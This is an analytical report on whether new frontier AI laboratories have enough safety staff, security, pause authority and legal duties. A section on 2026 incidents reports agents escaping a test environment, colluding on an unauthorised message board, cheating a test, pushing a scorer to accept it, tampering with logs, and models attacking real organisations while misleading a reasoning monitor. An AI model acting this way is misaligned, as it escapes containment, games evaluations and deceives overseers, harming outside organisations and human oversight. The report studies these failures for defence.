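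The counts of 15 and 200 probably differ mostly because they include different people. The Future of Life Institute's list has only nine safety papers from OpenAI in 2025. Anyone who estimates a team's size from its papers will miss the people who run tests before a launch, build filters and investigate misuse. A new developer needs those people first, so the broader count is more useful for judging its staffing.

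The choice of denominator matters as much. An earlier estimate by an insider, in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, put the company's research staff at roughly 100 people on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy, so about 21% of researchers worked on alignment. Alignment's share of the whole workforce is lower, and it falls whenever the company hires salespeople, even if the safety teams stay the same size.

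OpenAI and Anthropic have been hiring a lot of salespeople. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) categorised the roles that leading laboratories were advertising in early March. Sales and related work made up 31% of open roles at Anthropic, up from 17% a year earlier, and 28% at OpenAI, up from 18%. Research made up 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. OpenAI's 21 chip-design roles were 3% of its listings, which implies about 700 openings, about 50 of them in research.

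The analysis does not separate safety research from the rest. It also notes that postings describe the jobs a company wants to fill, not the staff it has, and that one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. Vacancies can still be informative over time. If a company advertises for a head of security in January and the same advertisement is up in July, the job has probably been empty for six months. Epoch AI has a database that includes staff numbers for many AI companies, but its daily archive of postings covers only Anthropic and OpenAI. Anyone watching a newer developer would have to save its careers page themselves.

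Percentages can also be misleading when a company is small. If Thinking Machines Lab had matched Olson's 3.4% when it had 120 employees, it would have had four safety staff, too few to keep one person on duty around the clock. A young company that advertises a higher percentage than the big laboratories may still have far fewer safety staff than the minimum.

### Where experienced people come from

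*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and another 500 in non-technical work such as policy. In 2022 the same author estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers. So only about 300 of the 600 technical workers can have had three years' experience, and fewer if some of the earlier group had left. The analysis estimates that the technical group grows by 21% a year, which would add about 126 people in the following year across all the companies, universities and charities in the field.

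These numbers are small, but a new developer could still fill the minimum roster. Only six of the roster's 27 people, those who work by day on evaluation, alignment and safeguards, would have to come from this group. Banks, cloud companies and social networks employ many people who know how to secure a network, manage an incident or catch abusive users, though they would have to learn how AI models fail. The shortage is worse among senior staff. A developer needs at least one person who has already taken a frontier model through testing and launch, and most people with that experience work for its competitors.

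FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expects many senior hires at new laboratories to be delayed by six to 12 months of garden leave, during which a departing employee stays on the payroll but may not start work elsewhere. The forecast covers senior researchers in general, and safety staff may have different contracts. But suppose Thinking Machines Lab had made an offer to a safety lead on the day it announced its gigawatt of computing power in March 2026. After six months of garden leave and six months learning the company's systems, that person would be fully useful in March 2027, about when the chips are due. A year of leave would delay this to September 2027. A developer that wants its safety lead to be ready when the chips arrive should therefore make the offer before it signs the contract for them.

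Developers can hire junior staff much faster than senior staff. Pasricha reported in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that Anthropic had grown from 85 to 300 employees within a year. At that pace, newcomers soon outnumber the staff who can train them.

Safety staff at a new laboratory often come from an older one. When Jan Leike, one of OpenAI's safety leaders, moved to Anthropic in 2024, Fortune (2024) noted that he was not the first to make that move over safety concerns, and that former OpenAI executives had founded Anthropic. That August, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had fallen from about 30 to 16. Not all of those who left went to competitors, but those who did added to a competitor's staff while reducing OpenAI's.

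Staff moves between laboratories can still reduce the overall risk. An evaluator probably adds more as the tenth at a new laboratory than as the two-hundredth at OpenAI, provided the new laboratory's models are as dangerous. If those models are a year behind, the evaluator has moved away from the greatest risk. A founder who recruits a whole team from a leading laboratory shortens the new company's capacity lag and may lengthen the old one's. The effect on the old company matters to an official responsible for the whole industry, but gives an investor in the new company little reason for concern.

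New laboratories add to the supply of skilled staff when they train people, which the Future of Life Institute also tracks. Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship for safety researchers, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all supply mentors to MATS, a training programme in the same field. The institute found no formal mentoring programme at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. Training takes time, so a company that needs staff within a year will be tempted to poach them and leave the training to others.

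### How far headcount can be trusted

Defenders of the laboratories can object that counting safety staff misses most of the safety work, because ordinary engineers do it. This objection has some merit. Anthropic's survey answer said the company began as a safety research laboratory, and an engineer who fixes a permissions bug in the training cluster may do more for security than an additional member of the security team. If 2,000 engineers each spent 5% of their time on such work, they would do the work of 100 full-time staff, and none of the estimates would include it.

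Making safety everyone's job works better for some tasks than for others. Engineers across a company can write safer code and build safeguards into a product as they go, but overnight alarms need one specific person on call at a time. Engineers are also poor judges of whether their own model is ready, because they have a launch date to meet. A developer that says safety is everyone's job should therefore be able to name the people who run its evaluations and answer its alarms, because if it cannot, that work is probably not getting done.

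Published research is another imperfect measure. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used an AI model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. It found that the share about safety was rising at OpenAI and falling steadily at Anthropic. But the Future of Life Institute counted seven technical safety papers from Anthropic in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 20 in 2025. Both findings can be right, because Anthropic's other research may have grown faster. Neither is a good measure of staffing for the jobs a new developer has to fill first, because people who respond to alarms rarely write papers.

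The most serious weakness of headcount as a measure is that a company can employ safety staff and ignore them. Kokotajlo said that people focused on AGI safety at OpenAI were "being increasingly marginalized". Rosie Campbell, who joined the company's AGI readiness team in 2021 and left in 2024 after OpenAI disbanded it, testified in the Musk trial in May 2026. Piedmont Exedra lists her among three witnesses who suggested that OpenAI was not fulfilling its mission. According to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*, she said that Microsoft had made GPT-4 available in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it.

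Both are former employees with grievances, and Musk's lawyers called Campbell to help their case. Kolter testified that other teams had taken over some of the research from the groups OpenAI dissolved. But the company's own survey answer supports the critics. For the release covered by the survey, outside testers finished their safety tests only after OpenAI had deployed the model widely among its own staff. More testers would not have changed that, because the problem was the order in which the company did things.

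A small group of researchers can also have a lot of influence. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that elite researchers were pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for change from within. A laboratory that depends on a few dozen people to train its models has to listen when they threaten to leave, whichever team they belong to. A new company depends on its key researchers even more, so it is worth finding out what they think about safety as well as how many staff have safety roles.

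A panel with the authority to halt a launch still needs staff to run the tests and bring it the results in time. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, one of its sharpest critics told Fortune (2025) that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's panel, particularly if it could hire people.

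## The security a frontier developer needs

A new developer needs working security before its first valuable model exists, because it cannot recall a stolen model the way it can withdraw a faulty service within hours.

### What to protect, and from whom

Model weights are the obvious target, because a few terabytes of files hold the result of all the chips, data and research that went into training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), introduced the standard scale of AI security. It focuses on weights partly because they are easier to guard than most other secrets, since the files are large and most staff can use a model without being able to read its weights.

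Training code and research know-how are harder to guard. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), they are spread across documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and a brief conversation can reveal some of them. The report lists 44 ways of attacking them and has its own five-level scale. The founders of a three-month-old company could already have valuable ideas, even if the company has no model worth stealing.

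A developer also has to protect its internal tools, such as test environments, the software that scores models during training, and the accounts that AI agents use. Someone who tampers with these could make a model unsafe without stealing anything. RAND's 2024 scale covers only the theft of weights, so a developer could reach a high level on it and still have badly guarded test environments.

The attackers range from amateurs to criminal gangs and the intelligence services of large states. Insiders are a separate problem because they already have access, and RAND's experts generally agreed that they are a significant risk. The scale's definitions leave out the developer's own AI agents, which, like insiders, have working logins, but can also run all night in thousands of copies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company must now plan both for its own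 models breaking out of its systems and for outsiders using AI models against it.

### RAND's five levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff at frontier AI companies. They listed 38 ways of stealing model weights, asked the experts which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, and generally assigned each defence to the lowest security level where the attack it stops becomes feasible. Each level also includes all the measures from the levels below it.

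| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates | – |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, searches for stray copies, outside break-in tests, responders on call day and night | – |
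| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | A few central stores of weights, software that makes copying hard, a programme against insider threats | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, isolated storage, vetting of investors | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, top-secret handling, in-house or extremely reliable suppliers | 8 |

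RAND's standard for the first four security levels is that a system can "likely" stop the attackers in question, but for SL5 it is only that someone could plausibly claim the system can stop them.

RAND also listed urgent measures for frontier developers, including bringing all copies of the weights into a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, and hiring outside teams to attempt realistic break-ins. It thought a company that prioritised these measures could carry out most of them within about a year. Confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it, would be harder. Defences against the most capable states might take about five years, and in 2024 no one could achieve SL5.

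RAND generally recommends getting one security level working properly before paying for the next. The exception is a company that must climb several levels in a few years, which should start the slowest measures of the higher levels early. Most new developers that have ordered a gigawatt of computing capacity are in this position.

The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The scale is therefore more reliable at the levels a new company will reach first.

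They also argued about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most, and about whether limiting the flow of data out of a system is worth the trouble. A calculation shows how the two are connected. RAND suggests that each approved researcher might be allowed to take 1 gigabyte a month out of the secure system, with perhaps 50 such accounts. It also advises assuming that a thief would compress each weight to four bits. A model the size of Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling would then take up about 490 gigabytes:

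- Over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits per second, it would leave in six and a half minutes.
- Through one researcher's allowance, it would take about 40 years.
- Through all 50 allowances together, it would take less than ten months.

RAND adds that a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities, and 50 accounts could leak that much in about ten weeks. The limit protects the weights well against one dishonest researcher but much less well against someone who has taken over the whole team's accounts.

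### Standards since 2024, and where developers stand

Much of the later work has aimed at Security Level 5 (SL5), the top of the scale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, including AI companies, chip makers and national security officials, who are working out how to reach SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, May 2026) starts with what a developer has to plan years ahead, such as its buildings, hardware and organisation.

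*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that private companies cannot reach SL5 without the government, because each extra layer of protection costs much more than the last, most of the benefit goes to the public, and no company can run its own counterintelligence against foreign spies. The argument is stronger for counterintelligence than for isolated facilities, which defence contractors already run. RAND's lead author has proposed a national effort in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the Institute for Progress.

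New developers need help reaching lower security levels, and less of it is available. The agenda for a July workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, listed a talk on a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026). NIST also published a draft that month, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft analyses threats to AI data centres and gaps in their defences, and recommends basic fixes.

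The Foundation for American Innovation suggests using a proven general security standard, with additions, until an AI-specific one is ready. It warns that monitoring tools made for office networks may not handle the volume of data in an AI cluster, and that a company will hesitate to shut machines down during an attack because it would lose computing time.

*Security*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, reported that no leading developer publicly states which security level it has reached, and that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops. Any company that allowed this would have failed SL2. The talk is undated, so practice may have improved since.

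Anthropic has published one of the fuller accounts of a developer's security, though it does not give a RAND level. In April 2026 its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because it was using so many AI agents. The company then cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

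RAND's 2024 list of security measures to complete "within about a year" included reducing the number of people with access. Almost two years later, Anthropic, one of the richest and most safety-minded developers, was still working on it. Anthropic may have followed the advice, because access grows again whenever a company adds staff, tools and agents. But the delay suggests treating "within about a year" as a best case. The 150 engineers also outnumbered the entire staff of Thinking Machines Lab that spring. A smaller company has less to secure, but some of the work, such as isolating a cluster, depends on the size of the cluster and not on the number of employees.

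### What money buys and what takes time

Most of the security measures RAND describes have one part that a company can buy and another that it cannot, though RAND does not sort them this way.

| Measure | What money buys quickly | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Login and encryption | Security keys, encrypted storage, commercial software | Little, if the company starts with them |
| Staff vetting | Background checks | Government vetting, and managers who know their staff well enough to notice a change |
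| Control of copies | A central storage system | Finding old copies and rewriting the tools that use them |
| Incident response | Outside responders on a retainer | Drills, and knowing which systems the company can safely cut off |
| Supply chain | Software that lists every component | Reviewing suppliers and replacing those that fail |
| Break-in tests | An elite outside team | Repairing what the team finds, then testing again |

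A background check covers only a person's past. SL3 adds an ongoing programme against insider threats, and SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving AI developers more access to the government's vetting programmes. A company could not speed up such vetting by paying more, so it should apply before making job offers.

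Vetting investors, an SL4 measure, is even harder to do late. A new developer raises most of its money before it has a security team, and it can't easily return a billion dollars if it later finds a problem with the investor.

Supply-chain control is slow because it depends on other companies. At SL3, RAND wants the developer to monitor and secure everything it buys, even air conditioners, and a supplier with many other customers may be slow to change its practices for a new customer.

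A hypothetical company illustrates how purchases and practice combine to control the copies of a model's weights. It starts in January with ten people, and in the first week it buys encrypted storage that logs every access, which covers most of what SL1 requires for weights. In March it trains its first large model for 30 days and saves the unfinished model every four hours, which leaves 180 sets of weights. Researchers copy some of them to other machines for experiments, and one set goes to an outside tester.

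In April the company hires a head of security, who starts the search SL2 calls for to find stray copies. A script finds them in a day, but working out who made each one and whether anything still depends on it takes three weeks, because two of the people who know are busy with the next model and a third has left.

In May the company adopts the SL3 rule. Weights stay in a few central places, and anyone who wants a full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. The evaluation team's tools stop working because they read the weight files directly, and engineers spend five weeks rewriting them. The company moves its weights to its big cluster in a single approved transfer at the end of June, when the cluster is ready and the company is six months old. It has not yet tested the procedure at night or while the head of security is away.

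Only the first week's work consisted of buying something. Consultants could have helped with the search, but they would have had to question the same three people. Setting up central storage in January, when there was nothing to find or rewrite, would have avoided most of the work between April and June. A new company therefore has an advantage over an old one, but only until its first large training run.

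### Owning a data centre or renting one

RAND's measures imply a division of duties between landlord and tenant, and it changes from level to level.

At SL1 and SL2, RAND counts its requirement for guards and restricted entry as met if the weights are in a standard cloud provider's data centre. A developer that rents therefore has this protection from its first day, without having to recruit and train its own guards. RAND had established providers in mind, though, and some of the companies that now rent out AI chips are nearly as new as their customers.

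Under SL3, the tenant takes back some of that work. The machines that hold weights should not run anything for other customers, and any cloud network should be reserved for sensitive data. RAND also wants the developer or a high-end security firm, not the building's owner, to handle physical security. Guards should sweep the premises for intruders about once an hour and for unauthorised devices about once a month. A tenant can put all this into a contract, but it has to negotiate the terms before signing, when it is usually in a hurry to get chips.

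At SL4 and above, the developer may have to change the hardware and the layout of the data centre. A developer that owns its data centre can design for this from the start, but one that rents needs a landlord who is willing to rebuild. A landlord with a waiting list of less demanding customers may refuse.

Some duties stay with the developer at every level. It decides who may use the weights, vets its own staff, reads its own logs and contains its own agents. Guarding the building does not help when an employee publishes a login key by mistake, as happened at xAI.

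Other duties are not clearly assigned to either company and are easy to miss. The landlord usually repairs the machines, so its technicians can touch hardware that holds the tenant's weights. The landlord may also be the first to notice an intruder, and the tenant needs to hear about it within minutes. At the Helios campus, a warning from Galaxy's staff might have to go through CoreWeave before it reached OpenAI. The landlord may also be a competitor of the tenant, as xAI is for Anthropic.

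The contract should also settle who pays for chips that sit idle while the developer investigates a break-in. A developer that has to pay the full rent, estimated earlier at about $21 million a day for a gigawatt site, will be tempted to keep training.

For most new developers, renting from an experienced provider is probably safer up to SL3, because it frees a small security team to work on access and agents. Owning makes more sense for a developer that expects to need SL4 and can wait for construction.

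### Break-ins by developers' own models in 2026

The incidents of 2026 were failures to contain models rather than to protect them from theft. Models at two of the world's most experienced developers got out of test environments and into other organisations' computers.

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July after exploiting a previously unknown flaw in their sealed test environment. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposted the opening of their report.

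*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had placed in separate environments meant to be isolated, used a shared message board that nobody had authorised. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the test they were taking. They then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. RAND's SL2 already requires logs that nobody can edit, and a developer should apply that rule to its agents as well as its staff.

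Anthropic's models could reach the internet without exploiting an unknown flaw, because their test environment was connected to it. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests in which the models had to break into fictional companies. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests. The models entered the systems of three real organisations, mostly through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. A fourth case, from January, came to light in August.

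Several organisational failures made this possible:

- Neither company checked the network before the tests began, and each was unaware of the open connection.
- The instructions did not say which systems were off limits.
- Anthropic relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.
- It generally checked only a sample of the records, and only after the tests had finished.
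- The security drive that began in April had concentrated on other systems and missed outside test environments.

Checking only a sample of test runs was a particularly weak way to detect break-ins. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real system, or about one in 23,500. A check of a random 1% of those runs would have had about a 6% chance of finding any of the six. Anthropic began the full search only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. The two organisations it managed to reach in July had noticed nothing.

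Even the full search missed the January case, which was among records that Anthropic had not realised came from tests with internet access. Anthropic found these records while collecting material for METR. In September, it reported a much wider search of about 481 million records, which found no other cases as severe. Such searches are possible only if a company keeps its records and knows which test produced each one. A new developer that deletes logs to save storage could not tell whether its models had done the same thing.

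Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models, which had apparently believed that the targets were simulated. By September it thought that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Researchers reran parts of the most worrying case with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model, Claude Mythos 5, still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of a similar test, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

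An operator therefore cannot count on a model to detect a mistake in the set-up and stop. A monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet, the cheapest of these defences, would have prevented all four incidents.

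A newcomer might do better because it runs fewer tests, its models may be less capable, and it can learn from other companies' mistakes. At Anthropic's rate, a developer with 5,000 test runs would have had roughly a one-in-five chance of a break-in. But that rate depends on how many test environments have an open connection, and a team that has never set up a test environment is likely to leave more of them open. Having models a year behind the frontier would provide only modest protection, since weak passwords were enough to let the models in.

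New developers are also more exposed to the kind of misunderstanding Anthropic had, because they depend more on outside companies. Testers, a cloud provider and a security contractor may each assume that another has closed the connection. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm before every test that the environment is sealed, to state what is off limits, to check that the task has a solution, and to watch the test as it runs. A new company could adopt these rules in its first week, but it would need longer to find an employee who understands all the contractors' systems well enough to notice a missed check.

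According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents like these systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. A small company with few incidents of its own may learn mainly from other developers' reports.

Anthropic did well to halt all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, before it knew whether its models had entered any real systems. A new developer can do the same only if the person who finds such a record is allowed to stop the tests without waiting for proof.

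## Who can stop a training run, and what the law requires

Pausing a training run is technically simple. Hardware faults often interrupt large runs, and engineers restart them from the last saved copy. Deciding who may order a pause is harder, because a gigawatt of idle chips wastes about $21 million a day and someone senior will usually want to continue.

### One alarm at two companies

Suppose a developer is three weeks into reinforcement learning at a gigawatt site. A routine test of a saved copy shows that the model can now carry out a simulated attack on a company's network from start to finish. The developer's safety framework lists this ability as a reason to stop and add safeguards.

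If a test suggests that a model could help someone make biological weapons, the company might have a few days to check the result while training continues, because nobody outside the company can use an unfinished model unless they steal it. A result about hacking is more urgent because the model writes and runs programs during reinforcement learning, so it could attack a real network before training ends.

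At a company that has filled the necessary roles, the next day might go like this:

- At 2 p.m. the evaluator on duty sees the result and repeats the test to rule out a grading error. The rules give her an hour before she must raise the alarm, whether or not she has finished.
- At 3 p.m. the incident commander pauses the run and blocks access to the saved copies. He needs nobody's permission.
- By 6 p.m. he has told the heads of safety and training, the chief executive and the board's safety committee. Security staff are checking whether the model has tried anything similar on real systems.
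- At 9 a.m. on Wednesday the head of safety recommends restarting without internet access and with a monitor that can block the model's actions. The chief executive agrees, but cannot restart the run until the board's committee agrees too.
- The incident commander files a record of the copy and test used, who learned of the result and when, the decision, the reasons for it and any objections.

The 18-hour pause wastes about $16 million of computing time. California's main AI safety law, SB 53, treats a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in damage as a catastrophe. If the pause would prevent $1 billion in damage, it is worth its cost when the chance of that damage is above 1.6%. But the company pays for the pause, while other people would suffer most of the damage, so anyone considering only the company's money will want much stronger evidence before stopping.

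Now suppose the founder alone decides whether to stop the run. The evaluator messages him at 3 p.m., but he is on a flight until midnight, and the run continues in the meantime. When he lands, he calls the head of training, who thinks the test is unreliable, and the founder tells everyone to carry on. Nobody writes this down. If the model breaks into another company's systems a week later, investigators will have to rely on people's memories. The evaluator may also hesitate to contact the founder next time.

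A founder with sole authority can act faster than a committee and may understand the model better than any outside director. In a company of 40 people, most members of an employee safety committee would depend on the founder anyway. But a founder can keep these advantages and still let the person on duty pause a run, which takes only a one-page memo. He would give up more control by requiring an outside director's agreement to restart the run, so his response to that suggestion is more informative.

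### Authority at the leading laboratories

Even the largest developers have not fully settled who can overrule whom. OpenAI's leadership can override its internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and recommends how to respond, according to the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 AI Safety Index. The index recommends removing that power. Its reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives, and they criticised Meta's framework for giving the board no power over deployment decisions. They credited Anthropic for having a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is accountable for its safety framework.

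An override is not necessarily a flaw, because advisers can be wrong and somebody has to make the final decision. OpenAI's safety panel, headed by Zico Kolter, can also halt a launch. In the example, though, the alarm came weeks before any launch, so a power that covers only releases would not have helped. An outside judge should ask separately who can stop a release, internal use and training.

The index's evidence ends on June 3, 2026, and comes mostly from public documents and companies' own answers, so companies may have private rules that the reviewers did not see. OpenAI paused parts of its training after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. That shows its leaders will stop a run when they think it necessary, but it doesn't show whether anyone could stop one against their wishes.

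Internal use needs its own decision-makers because it can begin long before release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a board to oversee decisions about internal deployment and a team to monitor the systems day to day. It also recommends rules on which employees and AI systems may use the newest model, and a written account of the model's abilities and safeguards before internal use begins. A start-up could hardly staff both bodies in full, but it could assign the monitoring to its evaluators and the decisions to three people, including one from outside the company.

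### Weaker pledges to pause

Several leading developers once promised to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous to handle. The index's reviewers found that four of them had weakened or dropped those promises:

- Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do.
- OpenAI's updated framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour.
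- Google DeepMind in effect removed the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.
- Meta also retreated, though the index gives less detail.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) had already reached similar conclusions, finding that some commitments had weakened without clear justification and that several developers measured their risk relative to competitors. That paper and the institute's work are not fully independent, because Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a non-profit that gave the institute some of its evidence on frameworks.

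Developers have a serious argument for making a pause conditional, because if the most careful company stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead. The reviewers reply that each company can then cite the others as an excuse, and standards fall at all of them. According to the index, the companies' recent calls for a joint pause do not define what would trigger it, what would end it or who would decide.

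A newcomer has less reason than a leader to make its pledge to pause conditional. If its models are a year behind the frontier, pausing doesn't give up the lead, because others already have it. The pause could still ruin the company, but that is a financial risk to its investors, not a safety reason to keep training. A newcomer that copies a leader's current framework will also copy the weaker pledge, perhaps without noticing that an earlier version was stronger.

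### The laws and their thresholds

Three American states and the European Union have laws that require frontier developers to manage severe risks.

| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue threshold for heavier duties | Takes effect | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
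| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Follows the same template | $500 million | Audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 covers anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP, or has started a run and intends to use that much, so the law applies from the first day of a large run. Reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning count towards the total, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

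The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

New York first passed a stricter law, then amended it to be closer to California's. Governor Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026, and the Department of Financial Services will write rules and enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended text, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also pay a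 share of the regulator's costs and file a statement of who owns them. A privately held company's statement must name everyone with a stake of 5% or more. If the state publishes these statements, they would be useful to anyone assessing a new laboratory.

In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law and the first to require a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue (Washington Examiner, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*).

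The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP, and the gigawatt site in the earlier example would reach it in under six hours. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", although the developer can try to show that it does not. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold. It must also test and secure the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing the EU's Code of Practice, which commits them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria, as Stelling and colleagues describe.

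The dates and fines in the table come from the Act as passed in 2024. A company with no turnover could still face a €15 million fine. But the duties apply to developers that put a model on the European market, so a laboratory that uses its model only internally is mostly outside the Act.

The US federal government relies mainly on cooperation. An executive order of June 2, 2026 expressly creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance for AI models, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Developers may choose to give the government up to 30 days of early access to models with advanced hacking abilities, under a classified test that the Treasury and security agencies design (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The White House finalised this voluntary framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A new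 developer without government contacts would have struggled to find out how the process worked.

Even without a licensing system, the government can block a model. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, under an export-control directive that cited national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. Both cases concern access to finished models, so they are weak evidence that the government could stop a training run.

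Congress may override the state laws. A bipartisan House draft would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Senate negotiators also want to override them, but their draft would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A new developer would have lighter duties if Congress only overrode the state laws, and possibly much heavier ones under the Senate draft, depending on which companies it covered.

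### A gigawatt and no revenue

Under the three state laws, most of the duties that concern safety capacity do not yet apply to a laboratory that has a gigawatt of chips but no product or revenue.

| Duty | When it begins | Applies to this laboratory? |
|---|---|---|
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Start of a run above 10^26 FLOP | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Start of such a run | Yes |
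| Let safety staff report serious dangers without punishment, and tell them their rights (California) | Start of such a run | Yes |
| Publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses | First release to outsiders | No |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | After a year with over $500 million in revenue | No |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | After such a year | No |
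| Give safety staff an anonymous reporting channel (California) | After such a year | No |
| File a statement of ownership (New York) | After such a year | No |
| Hire an independent auditor every year (Illinois) | 90 days after first qualifying as large, from 2028 | No |

Even the duties that do apply are weak. California and New York reserve their civil penalties for large developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it. The whistleblower rules are an exception because employees can sue, but in California they protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If a laboratory has hired nobody for this work, the rules protect none of its staff, although general whistleblower law may.

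Both states also define an incident narrowly. A theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. Deception by a model counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The alarm in the earlier example would not count, because a simulated attack harms nobody. Neither company would have to report it to either state immediately, though a large developer might have to include it in its next summary of internal risks.

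The gap can last a year or more. Suppose a company gets its gigawatt on January 1, 2027, launches a product in July and earns $600 million by the end of December. It becomes a large developer on January 1, 2028, and Illinois's audit requirement begins at the end of March. During 2027 the site could have performed about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP, nearly 160 times the threshold in SB 53. If the company earned only $400 million, the heavier duties would not start until 2029 at the earliest.

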